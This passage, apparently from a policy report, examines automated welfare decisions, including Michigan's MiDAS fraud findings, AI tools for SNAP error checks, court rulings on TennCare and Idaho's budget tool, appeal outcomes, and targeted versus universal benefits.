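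The law's role is harder to separate from the tax office's. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, then ruled in October 2019 that the same legislation allowed smaller, proportionate repayments. The parliamentary committee criticised the lawmakers and the courts as well as the tax office.

### How Michigan's MiDAS turned a discrepancy into fraud

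Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to handle unemployment insurance. The software compared workers' claims with their employers' reports. When the two didn't match, it could issue a fraud finding "without any human intervention", a claimants' representative told Michigan Public (2015).

A mismatch can have innocent causes, such as a worker and an employer giving different dates for the last day of work. News From The States' *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) describes how MiDAS treated any mismatch, however minor, as possible fraud and gave the claimant ten days to respond. The agency then demanded roughly five times the benefit it had paid.

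Like Robodebt, the agency averaged wages, and it created some of the discrepancies itself by averaging the quarterly totals that employers reported. In one stage of its review, which covered cases with some staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) found this averaging in 72% of the fraud findings it had reversed.

The most quoted error rate for MiDAS is 93%. It comes from the first 22,427 cases that the agency re-examined, of which 20,965 turned out not to be fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017). The full review, which Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) summarises, produced a lower rate:

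| Who made the original decision | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the computer raised the case | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | about 70% |

These figures leave out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. They also measure errors about fraud, which requires intent. In most of the reversals, the claimant had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat, so they owed the overpayment but not the penalty. Others owed nothing, because they had not earned the wages in the weeks they claimed for.

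Investigators had a lower error rate than the computer alone, though the two may have handled different kinds of case. That rate was still 44%, so involving an official does not guarantee a sound decision.

Michigan also had a financial reason to find fraud. Fraud fines made up most of the unemployment agency's contingent fund, which grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database. The fines added to the fund whether or not the people paying them had committed fraud. The legislature voted to use $10 million from the fund to balance the state budget. Part of the growth may have come before MiDAS, and the figures don't prove that anyone designed the system to raise money.

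Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, and by August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024, a court approved a further $20 million to settle a class action (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the settlement covered only about 3,000 people, who were to get back more than the agency had taken from them. The agency had wrongly accused about 40,000 people, but the settlement was for those who had been forced to pay or had lost tax refunds without a chance to defend themselves (Michigan Public, 2023). More than 1,000 of the people accused had declared bankruptcy.

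### The American penalty for food-stamp errors

Michigan is now using AI to check food stamps, officially the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). States run the programme, but until now the federal government has paid for all the benefits. Under a law that President Trump signed in July 2025, states with high payment error rates must start paying a share in October 2027. Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) sets out the bands:

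| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs | States in the band, fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | 9 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to 13.32% | 15% | 13 |
| Above 13.32% | 15%, after a delay | 6, plus Washington, D.C. |

States can use their 2026 rate for the first year if it is lower than their 2025 rate. *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026) estimates that states would pay about $9 billion that year at their 2025 rates. The report comes from a think tank that wants Congress to repeal the charge.

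To calculate the rate, state reviewers investigate a random sample of households on SNAP, and federal reviewers check about a third of those cases again. They add up the overpayments and underpayments, then divide by all the benefits paid to the sample. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, explain that errors of $58 or less did not count in fiscal year 2026. For a household entitled to $300 a month, or to nothing, the rules work like this:

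| What the state does | Correct benefit | Benefit paid | Counted as error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays too much | $300 | $400 | $100 |
| Pays too little | $300 | $200 | $100 |
| Pays slightly too much | $300 | $340 | $0 |
| Pays an ineligible household | $0 | $300 | $300 |
| Refuses an eligible household | $300 | $0 | $0 |

If the state refuses the family, the family loses $300 a month, three times as much as the underpayment, but the error rate doesn't rise. The advocacy group FRAC (2026) points out that a state could reach an error rate of zero by denying every application.

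A state could also lower its error rate by discouraging households whose benefits are hard to calculate. Suppose it pays $8 million a month to households with steady incomes, with errors of 2.5%, and $2 million to households whose earnings keep changing, with errors of 20%. Errors total $600,000, or 6% of all benefits. If extra paperwork drives away half of the second group, errors fall to $400,000 out of $9 million, or 4.4%. The state avoids a charge of 5% of its benefit costs, even though its staff are no more accurate and the families who left were eligible.

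The rate is also a noisy measure of a state's performance. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that its standard error averages about 1.1 percentage points, so a typical 95% confidence interval is 4.4 points wide, more than twice the width of the middle bands. An older penalty system, which still exists, allows for this error by using the bottom of the interval. The new charge uses the estimate itself, so a state that improves its work could still move into a more expensive band by chance.

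States could earn federal bonuses for good performance, including low rates of faulty denials, until Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018. The federal government still measures faulty denials and can require a state to plan how to reduce them, but faulty denials do not affect the new charge.

### AI tools for cutting the error rate

States are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to catch mistakes before they pay benefits, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (30 November 2026). Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* describes four states' plans. Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines AI with fixed rules to find possible errors in a case before staff approve it. Nevada has spent about $1 million on SAS software that gives cases a risk score so staff can check the riskiest first. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on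 the same product and expects it to be fully working by early 2027. Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning.

The published results are mostly about money. SAS reported that its software helped Nevada's staff find $130,000 in monthly overpayments in its first two months. Michigan ran 17,500 reviews in three months and found more than $150,000 in "potential payment errors". Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) attributes that sum to about 1,500 reviews, or about $100 per review, while Blake attributes it to all 17,500, or less than $9 per review.

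A state could save far more than these sums by moving into a lower band. Nevada's error rate was 6.22%, and Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that it would owe about $50 million a year. If that is 5% of its benefits, preventing $130,000 of errors a month would cut the rate by about 0.16 points, which is most of the reduction Nevada needs to get below 6% and owe nothing.

Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags cases with nothing wrong. In July 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan requested records, including any evidence that the tool works on complicated applications and on applications from people whose first language isn't English. Nevada says its software has not caused any wrongful denials or delays, but Blake's article gives no data to verify this.

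All three states already using or installing these tools say that staff will make the final decisions. This is better than MiDAS's fully automatic findings, but Michigan's investigators also made the final decisions in the cases with a 44% reversal rate. Caseworkers also risk adding to the error rate if they approve a flagged household, but not if they refuse it.

It also matters whether staff treat a flag as a possible mistake or as suspected fraud. Michigan's chief operating officer for health and human services told state senators that the tool could target cases "most likely for fraud", News From The States reported. But the payment error rate does not measure fraud, and most errors are unintentional.

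Government Executive (2026) describes another use of AI, in which a caseworker asks how a new rule or a change in income affects a benefit and gets an answer with sources. Such a tool could reduce staff mistakes without assigning applicants risk scores, though a wrong answer could still lead to a wrongful refusal.

### Have wrongful denials increased?

SNAP had 42.2 million recipients in May 2025 and 36.6 million a year later, a fall of more than 13%. *Food stamp enrollment plunges as Trump’s demand for more paperwork pushes poor* (Mulvihill, Lichtenberg and Schuettler, 2026) reports that it is too early to tell how many of those who left were still eligible. The same law extended work requirements to more people, so many lost their benefits because the rules changed. Rachel Sheffield of the conservative Heritage Foundation told the reporters that some of the fall was probably a natural decline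 after the pandemic, and that it would be progress if people were leaving SNAP because they had found work.

The closest thing to a national measure of wrongful denials is the case and procedural error rate. Reviewers take a sample of households that a state has refused, suspended or removed, and count the cases in which the state made a wrong decision or broke the procedural rules, for example by sending an unclear or late letter. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* gives a rate of 44.5% for fiscal year 2023, but the decision itself was wrong in 17% of cases, or about one in six. FRAC is therefore mistaken when it treats the whole rate as the share of people wrongly denied.

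The national case and procedural error rate, based on states' own figures, fell from 40.8% in October through February of fiscal year 2025 to 36.4% in the same months of fiscal year 2026, according to NCDHHS's *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2026). It rose from 34.7% to 41.7% in Arizona and from 32.9% to 68.8% in Ohio, but fell from 68.3% to 17.8% in Oklahoma. The large swings in Ohio and Oklahoma may reflect changes in letters and procedures more than changes in the accuracy of decisions. The rate fell in Michigan and Nevada, but it also fell in most other states, so the declines are weak evidence about the two states' AI tools.

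The number of faulty cases may have risen even though the rate fell. This happened if states refused or removed over 12% more households than a year earlier.

The measure could miss many people in Arizona, where the SNAP rolls shrank from about 925,000 people in January 2025 to 435,196 in April 2026. The libertarian Cato Institute concluded that catching fraud did not explain the drop. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that Arizona refused applicants who couldn't document who lived with them, even when staff had no reason to doubt the applicants' statements. The state had also laid off about 160 eligibility specialists. The governor's press secretary told ProPublica that federal policy had forced the state to take "difficult but necessary steps" to reduce its error rate.

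Charisma Garcia, a 25-year-old mother of two in Phoenix, spent months trying to get the interview she needed for her application. She called for weeks and reached only a recording, then lined up at an office before sunrise and learned that it wasn't holding interviews. FRAC explains that when a state denies someone for not completing an interview, reviewers count the denial as correct, even if the applicant couldn't reach a caseworker.

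Arizona's losses seem to have come from paperwork and staff shortages rather than AI. The state has since dropped the household rule, hired more workers and let people submit documents online, and says these changes have slowed the decline.

### The case for looking for fraud

Overpayments are a real cost, making up 9.28% of SNAP benefits in fiscal year 2025, while underpayments made up 1.33%. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026), which oversees the programme, called the combined rate evidence of "significant waste at the state level". Its argument for making states pay has some merit, because states decide who gets benefits but, apart from occasional penalties, have not had to pay for their mistakes.

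The agency behind MiDAS also paid billions of dollars to actual fraudsters during the pandemic, and a later audit found more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes, according to Bridge Michigan. Such losses use up money that could have gone to eligible people, and they can weaken the public support that a programme needs to keep its funding.

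Most SNAP overpayments go to eligible households that receive the wrong amount, and state agencies caused more than half of the overpaid dollars in fiscal year 2023. Better training and simpler rules may reduce these errors more than searching for dishonest applicants. Checks for dead or imprisoned claimants are easier to defend, as long as staff confirm each match before payments stop. Pensioners in Haryana lost their money because the state stopped payments without confirming the matches.

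### Testing a tool for wrongful refusals

To show that a tool catches overpayments without excluding eligible people, a state would have to measure both outcomes. It could run the software on every case but show staff the flags for only a random half. If the tool works, that half should have fewer overpayments and underpayments than the other, and no more wrongful refusals or delays. Testing a tool before full adoption, as Amsterdam did with a welfare fraud model, also lets an agency abandon it if it fails.

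States already review a sample of refusals and removals for the procedural error rate. They could record which of those cases the software had flagged and publish the share in which the decision itself was wrong. The reviewers should not see the flags, because a flag could influence them as easily as it influenced the original caseworker. With a sample of 1,000 refusals, a state could estimate a wrongful refusal rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points.

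The state would also need to publish the number of refusals and reduce its reported savings by any benefits it later restored. To count people like Garcia, it would have to contact a sample of applicants who never completed an interview and find out whether they were eligible.

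## Do appeals restore people who were wrongly excluded?

An appeal restores a benefit only if the person learns of the decision, understands the reason for it, appeals before the deadline and gets a reviewer who will consider new evidence. Eligible people drop out at every stage, so even very good reviewers may restore benefits to only a few of them. Governments nevertheless often defend automated refusals by pointing out that people can appeal, as South Africa's Treasury did in court.

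Suppose a system wrongly removes 10,000 people. If 60% of them learn of it, 30% of those appeal and 70% of the appeals succeed, the agency restores 1,260 people.

| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Wrongly removed | 10,000 |
| Learn of the decision | 6,000 |
| Appeal | 1,800 |
| Get the benefit back | 1,260 |

If reviewers upheld every one of these appeals, the agency would restore benefits to 1,800 people, and the other 8,200 would still be without them. If twice as many people appealed and reviewers upheld the same share as they do now, the agency would restore benefits to 2,520.

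### Why appeal figures are a poor guide to accuracy

Suppose the same system also removes 40,000 people who are ineligible, and 2% of them appeal and lose. The agency then receives 2,600 appeals against 50,000 removals. It could truthfully report that 5% of people appealed and that it reversed 2.5% of its decisions, although 20% of the decisions were wrong. A critic could point out that 48% of appeals succeeded, but that figure overstates the error rate because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. To find the true error rate, the agency would have to recheck a random sample of all removals, including those that were never appealed.

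Idaho's figures have a similar gap. The state gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget for care at home, funded by Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), Judge Lynn Winmill noted that when staff reconsidered budgets set by the state's software, they raised 62% of them. Yet state officials estimated that the software gave only 10% to 15% of participants too little. Both figures can be right if most people who asked for reconsideration had a good reason to.

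The most detailed appeal figures come from TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, which covers about 1.7 million people. *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, gives the outcomes of 88,604 appeals that people filed on time between March 2019 and October 2022 after losing coverage or having their eligibility reviewed.

| Outcome | Appeals | Share |
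|---|---|---|
| TennCare resolved it for the appellant without a hearing | 74,629 | 84.2% |
| Hearing | 6,706 | 7.6% |
| No hearing and no favourable result | 5,767 | 6.5% |
| Appellant withdrew | 1,502 | 1.7% |

These figures show that TennCare agreed, on a second look, that a very large number of people whose coverage was at risk should have it. They do not mean that 84% of TennCare's decisions were wrong, because some people had lost coverage after missing a paperwork deadline and won their appeals once TennCare processed the paperwork.

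The share who appealed is harder to establish. More than 179,000 people received termination notices in the form TennCare used until December 2022. Probably fewer than half appealed on time, since some people appealed more than once.

Success rates elsewhere are far lower, at 7.5% in Telangana's re-verification and, according to the challengers in court, about 1% in South Africa. These rates can't show which system was most accurate, because a low rate may mean that the original decisions were sound or that reviewers relied on the same faulty records.

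### Who gives up, and why

Some people never learn of the decision. When TennCare moved its records to new software, TEDS, in 2019, it merged DiJuana Davis's family with another family that had the same case number. It then sent her letters to the wrong address, got no reply, and ended coverage for her and her five children. Davis found out three days later when she phoned. A call-centre worker wrongly told her that she could only apply again. Other parents learned from a paediatrician, a pharmacist or a nappy supplier that their children had no insurance.

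Others receive a letter that leaves out information they need. In 2023 TennCare told Patrick Guyton, a disabled man, that the monthly income limit for "the kind of TennCare Medicaid you get" was $914. His income was above that, and the letter didn't say which category it meant. He qualified under two other categories with higher limits, and his mother had already explained this on a form and attached proof. TennCare conceded its mistake after she appealed, about a week before he died.

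TennCare also closed appeals when people didn't identify what it called a valid factual dispute. This policy was hard on people who didn't know what had gone wrong. Carlissa Caudill, who had severe lung disease, qualified automatically because she received Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal payment for poor people who are old or disabled. TEDS hadn't detected this, and TennCare's questionnaire didn't ask about it. TennCare asked her to identify its mistake, then closed her appeal when she didn't reply. It restored her coverage two months later, after a legal aid group wrote to say she received SSI.

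In Idaho, many participants could not have appealed alone. A service coordinator testified that most of her clients couldn't read the budget notice and that none could prepare a case without a lot of help. The hearing itself usually took two to four hours. The state paid nobody specifically to help with appeals, and 859 participants had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them.

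Most of this evidence comes from lawsuits, and the people who testified were not a random sample. The Tennessee judge excluded the plaintiffs' expert partly because the expert had relied on cases the plaintiffs picked. The testimony is good evidence of how people drop out, but not of how many do. It probably also understates the problem, since the witnesses had all found a lawyer.

### How far reviewers defer to the computer

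A person who appeals on time may still face an official who trusts the software. Research on whether officials defer to software is mixed. In Poland, job-centre staff could change the category a computer assigned to an unemployed person, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. Some of the categories were presumably right, so the figure doesn't prove that staff were deferring to the computer.

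Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were more sceptical. They use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and a technical fault had produced wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, perhaps because they had other information about each family.

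Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found in experiments published in 2023 that participants, including Dutch civil servants, were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. The participants may still have followed both kinds of advice too readily.

These results suggest that human review works better when the reviewer has independent information and the power to act on it. Idaho's staff had both when they raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. The state later abolished that process. Under the replacement procedure, a hearing officer could send a case back but had no authority to change a budget.

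### What American courts have required

Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, American courts have treated a welfare benefit that someone already receives as a kind of property. The state must normally give the person notice, reasons and a chance to be heard before taking it away. To decide what else fairness requires, judges weigh what the person stands to lose, how far another safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what that safeguard would cost the government.

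The Arkansas case was about a different kind of notice, which a state must give the public before it makes a new rule. Nurses there used to decide how many hours of help disabled Medicaid recipients got at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. In 2016 an algorithm took over these decisions. Recipients who sued said it had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, Justia's summary of the state supreme court's decision to uphold a temporary order in their favour. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm for the roughly 8,000 people in the program because the state had not properly notified the public before adopting it, the Associated Press (2018) reported. Griffen then held the state's human services department in contempt for violating his order, according to Davis's *DHS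 found in contempt over rule changes*.

Griffen had ruled on how the state adopted the formula, so the state could bring it back by following the correct procedure, whether or not the hours it allotted were adequate. Federal officials told Arkansas that it could not go back to relying on nurses' discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. A legislative panel later cleared rules that would let the formula return. Its chairman said this was not the system legislators wanted, according to the same newspaper's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*.

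Idaho's court went further and examined the formula itself. The state had started with records for 3,512 people but built its budget tool from only 733 of them, because the rest had errors or gaps. It never checked how many people the tool left with too little. Winmill found the tool so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, which violated the constitution. He also found three faults in the appeals:

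- Participants had to show that they needed more money for their "health and safety", which nobody had defined.
- The state didn't explain why it had turned down a request for a higher budget.
- People could not use the booklet that assessors had filled in about them as evidence at a hearing.

The booklet's publisher objected that copying it would cost the company money and help people prepare their answers. Winmill decided that the risk of an uncorrected error mattered more, since a few points in the booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars. He also reasoned that a protective order could limit who saw the booklet. He gave the state 90 days to produce plans to share the booklet, define the standard, find every participant a suitable representative, and improve and regularly test the tool.

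The parties settled in 2016, but the state had still not introduced a fair new system when the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the process, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers (ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*). The state now says it will pay and train people to help with appeals (Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*). An earlier injunction gave participants more immediate protection by restoring their budgets to the levels before July 2011 and barring further cuts until the state could explain them properly.

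In August 2024, Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled that TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, had violated the Constitution, the Medicaid Act and disability law. Its automated eligibility system, TEDS, had not reliably considered some disability categories, yet TennCare told people in letters that it had checked whether they qualified for different kinds of coverage. Until December 2022, TennCare cited 95 pages of regulations in its termination letters instead of the rule that applied. The official in charge admitted knowing that the law required a specific citation, but said that other changes to the system were more urgent.

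Crenshaw also objected that TennCare's termination letters left out two rules. People who sent in missing paperwork within 90 days could have their coverage restored and backdated, and people with a good reason could appeal late. TennCare left the rules out because it feared that people would delay if they knew about them, but Crenshaw found no persuasive evidence that they would. During part of 2023, TennCare granted about 95% of the late-appeal requests that reached its lawyers, though few people could have known that they could ask.

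The state won on some points, as the plaintiffs had not shown that a letter must explain why someone fails to qualify under each of more than 40 categories. Crenshaw also acknowledged that the system works as intended for hundreds of thousands of people. He did not immediately order a remedy. *Federal court*, by the National Center for Law and Economic Justice, one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, explains that the two sides first had to attempt mediation twice. People who had lost coverage and had no lawyer therefore had a ruling in their favour but no order to reinstate them.

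### European limits on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, which would include stopping a benefit. Governments can still authorise such decisions through laws that contain suitable safeguards. The restriction would be weak if officials could avoid it by approving whatever the computer recommends. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

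The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim those benefits. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check data quality and design for human oversight, and people can ask for an explanation of decisions that seriously affect them. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027. The rules may also miss some of the systems that cause exclusion, because the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. A simple check of bank deposits against a fixed limit would probably fall outside that definition.

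### Correcting a fact or contesting the formula

An appeal against a proxy means test usually allows a household to correct its answers. If an interviewer recorded an iron roof and the roof is thatch, the agency can change the answer and recalculate the score. But the household often can't argue that it is poor despite its roof, or that the formula gives roofs too much weight. Correcting answers would not have helped the elderly couple in Zambia whose brick walls apparently counted against them, because their answers were already accurate.

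Appeals limited to factual corrections cannot fix most of the method's errors. The African simulations included no recording errors, yet even the better cut-off rule missed about half of the poorest fifth. Such appeals would have restored none of them. If the programme's rules define eligibility by the score, these households may not even have legal grounds for complaint.

Idaho's budget tool worked in a similar way. For one woman, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of where she lived. Her family could dispute how much help she needed with eating or washing, but a hearing officer could not change the dollar amount attached to each answer. Challenging those amounts took a class action, and the state had at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *ACLU Seeks Statewide Due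 Process Protections*.

An agency could let reviewers override a score when other evidence shows a household is in need. This would help the couple in Zambia, but it would also bring back the discretion that the formula was meant to remove. A written standard, like the one Winmill required for "health and safety", limits that discretion. If the programme has a fixed number of places, it would also need to reserve some for people who win their appeals, or each successful appeal would take a place from someone else.

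### Protection that does not depend on an appeal

Warning people before a benefit stops gives them time to object without a gap in payments, but only if they receive the letter and act on it. Backdating can't always repair the harm a gap causes. TennCare eventually backdated Davis's coverage, but she had already missed an operation that it had approved. By the time she could rearrange the operation, she was pregnant and could not have it, and she suffered complications that it would have prevented.

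Continuing benefits until a review ends prevents that kind of harm. TennCare gave people 40 days to appeal but continued coverage only for those who appealed within 20. Arkansas later proposed continuing home care during an appeal unless the person opted out, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services. This is a better default for people who don't know they have to ask for their benefits to continue.

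The cost depends on who is covered. In the earlier example, suppose the benefit is $200 a month and a review takes three months.

| Who stays on the benefit during the review | Paid to eligible people | Paid to ineligible people |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who appeal | $1.1 million | $0.5 million |
| Everyone the system would remove | $6 million | $24 million |

Paying only those who appeal is cheap, but it doesn't help the 8,200 eligible people who don't appeal. Paying everyone protects every eligible person, but it sends $4 to ineligible people for every $1 that reaches an eligible one. Some ineligible people might appeal just to get three more months of payments. An agency could discourage this by reclaiming the money from those who lose, but that would frighten off eligible people too. Caudill avoided treatment partly because TennCare had told her that she might have to repay the cost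 of care during an appeal.

Automatic re-checks require no action from the person. In 2020 TennCare began confirming with the Social Security Administration that someone had stopped receiving SSI before denying coverage on that basis. This check could have saved people like Caudill from having to prove a fact the federal government already knew. Crenshaw criticised TennCare for introducing it more than a year after launching the software.

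If a re-check caught 40% of the 10,000 wrongful removals before they took effect, it would protect 4,000 people. Appeals at the earlier rates would restore another 756 of the remaining 6,000, bringing the total to 4,756, almost four times as many people as appeals alone would help. Neither court ruling includes data on how many errors a real re-check catches, and the share would depend on what the agency checks. Repeating the original check would not reveal that a record is out of date, but asking a second source could.

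## Would covering more people do better than selecting more accurately?

A benefit for everyone, or for everyone in a broad group such as children or older people, avoids many of the mistakes that agencies would otherwise have to correct through appeals and re-checks, because nobody has to prove that they are poor. But it costs more, or pays each person less. Most simulations find that, with a fixed budget, selecting poor households reduces poverty more than paying everyone. The advantage is small where much of the population is poor or the selection works badly, and it can disappear if wider coverage leads to a much larger budget.

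### The case for paying a whole group

Kidd and Athias found exclusion errors below 10% in all four universal schemes they examined. Georgia's old-age pension and Mongolia's payment for children missed fewer than 2% of the people they were meant for. Brazil's Bolsa Família did best among schemes aimed at the poorest quarter or less of a group, but it still missed 44%. Kidd and Athias blame such errors partly on the belief that "the poor" are a fixed group, when households' incomes rise and fall from year to year.

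South Africa takes a middle course, using a simple means test to screen out better-off people instead of trying to find the poorest. Its grants for children and older people each reach more than 70% of their age group, with exclusion errors of 13% and 8% respectively. Neither grant excluded a measurable share of the poorest fifth.

A scheme that pays nearly everyone in a group is bound to miss few of them, though, and these comparisons do not hold budgets equal. Kidd and Athias accept that universal schemes cost more but think the results justify the expense. Schemes for broad groups also leave out some poor people. A child benefit, for example, does not help a poor couple without children.

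Governments still have to identify people and pay them when a benefit is universal. Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, point out that most developing countries have no complete, duplicate-free list of residents. A pensioner whose fingerprint check fails could lose a universal pension as easily as a food ration. Even one extra condition can exclude many eligible people. Mexico and Vietnam offered pensions to older people who had no other state pension, but missed 40% and 48% of them, respectively.

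### What a fixed budget changes

The argument that removing ineligible recipients frees money for the poor holds only if the budget is too small to cover all the poor. In a thought experiment, Grosh and colleagues contrast this with a budget large enough to cover all the poor and any ineligible people on the programme. Removing ineligible people then saves money but doesn't bring in anyone who was left out, because they weren't excluded for lack of money.

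In a 2018 study comparing poverty with social assistance coverage, several African countries had budgets too small to cover everyone who was poor. In Ethiopia, 34% of people were poor and 8% received assistance. The figures were 34% and 6% in Kenya, and 47% and 13% in Tanzania. Even with no selection mistakes, these programmes would have missed at least 76% of poor people in Ethiopia, 82% in Kenya and 72% in Tanzania.

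Suppose a district has 1,000 households, 200 of them poor, and a budget of $20,000. Paying everyone gives each household $20. Paying only the 200 households with the lowest scores gives each of them $100. But if the formula has the average 51% error from the African surveys, only 98 of those 200 are poor.

| | Everyone paid | 200 lowest scores paid |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per recipient | $20 | $100 |
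| Poor households paid | 200 | 98 |
| Total reaching poor households | $4,000 | $9,800 |

Selecting recipients more than doubles the money that reaches poor households, but 102 of these households get nothing. Much of the dispute is about whether the larger total justifies excluding them.

### Equal budgets in nine African countries

Brown and colleagues also simulated payments to everyone and to broad groups, with the same budget they used to compare regression methods. The poverty rate started at 20%, and the budget equalled poor people's total shortfall below the poverty line. The last column shows how much of that shortfall the payments removed.

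| Who received the money | Poverty rate afterwards | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.1% | 20% |
| People aged 65 or over | 18.1% | 12% |
| Children, up to three per household | 17.0% | 22% |
| Children, older people, widows, disabled people and orphans | 17.1% | 20% |
| Households chosen by the basic proxy means test | 16.3% | 27% |
| Households chosen by a test with more traits | 15.4% | 35% |
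| Households chosen by quantile regression | 15.5% | 35% |

None of the methods did well, and more than three-quarters of the poor stayed poor under each. The basic test beat a payment to everyone by less than one percentage point. Paying for children did about as well as paying everyone and is much easier to explain than a regression-based test.

Payment size explains much of this. Splitting the budget among everyone gave each person about 5% of the poverty line, which lifted only people who were already just below the line out of poverty. The basic test selected about 8% of people and paid them an average of about 65% of the poverty line each. That was enough to lift nearly every poor person it selected out of poverty, but most recipients got more than they needed to reach the line, and four-fifths of the poor got nothing.

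Paying everyone beat the basic test in Ethiopia, Malawi and Mali, the three countries where the test labelled the fewest people as poor. Under the basic test, Mali's whole budget went to a single household that wasn't poor. Quantile regression, which selected far more people, beat paying everyone in all nine countries. The basic test's weak results are therefore better evidence against its fixed cut-off than against selection in general.

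Old data also made the basic test less useful. In the five countries with repeat surveys, the test reduced poverty to 16.1% with current data but only to 18.9% with scores one or two years old. Paying everyone reduced poverty to 17.0%, and paying for children reduced it to 16.8%, so both did worse than the test with current data but better than the test with old scores. Most of this reversal came from Ethiopia and Nigeria, where the old scores put more than 96% of the poor above the fixed line. In Malawi, the test did slightly better than paying everyone even with old scores.

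### Evidence that favours selection

Hanna and Olken judged selection more favourably, using surveys of 263,705 households in Indonesia and 46,305 in Peru. They fitted a proxy means test to half of each sample and tested it on the other half. They kept the total budget at the size of an existing national programme and varied the cut-off, from paying almost nobody to paying everyone. They compared the results using a formula that gives more weight to a dollar when it goes to a poorer household.

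Paying a narrow group did best in both countries. The inclusion errors below are recalculated from their figures as a share of recipients.

| | Indonesia | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| People in the target group | 33% | 28% |
| People paid by the best programme | 19% | 18% |
| Exclusion error | 58% | 52% |
| Inclusion error | 26% | 26% |

Part of this exclusion is deliberate. A programme that pays 19% of the population must exclude at least 42% of a target group that makes up 33% of it. Hanna and Olken accept this because larger payments to the very poorest carry so much weight in their formula.

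Abolishing the eligibility test would save little money, since selection cost only 0.8% of the transfer budget in Indonesia and 1.7% in Peru. But it would remove a good deal of unfairness between similar households. This problem was worst at cut-offs in the middle of the range, where households with nearly the same consumption got different results about 30% of the time in Indonesia and 20% in Peru.

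Differences in method explain some of the apparent conflict between these results and the African ones. Hanna and Olken chose the best cut-off for each country, whereas the basic test in Africa used a fixed line that selected too few people. Their formula also gives more weight to the poorest than a simple poverty rate does. They did not simulate out-of-date scores, and they acknowledge that real errors may therefore be higher.

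*Accuracy and Poverty Impacts of Proxy Means-Tested Transfers*, a study of Bolivia by Klasen and Lange (2015), also found that very narrow programmes reduced poverty most. It describes the link between accuracy and the effect on poverty as weak.

The December 2025 version of *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, by Roshni Sahoo and her co-authors, covered 23 countries and compared selecting recipients with paying everyone. Their best selective policy for reducing extreme poverty to 1% would cost $170 billion a year, or 19% of the cost of paying everyone the full value of the poverty line. But the full poverty line is far more than most poor people need to escape poverty, so this comparison overstates the advantage of selection.

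A fairer alternative pays everyone in a country the same amount, set just high enough to reach the 1% goal there. The selective policy cost 52% as much, but it varied the payment from household to household, which few real programmes do. A simpler selective policy that paid every recipient the same amount cost $243 billion, about three-quarters as much as paying everyone. In some of the poorest countries, such as Malawi, paying everyone cost little more than the best selective policy.

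### More places or better predictions

A government that keeps a poverty test can spend extra money on improving the test or on paying more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* compares a small increase in the number of people a programme covers with a small improvement in prediction, and finds that covering more people is far more valuable than predicting better when the programme is very small.

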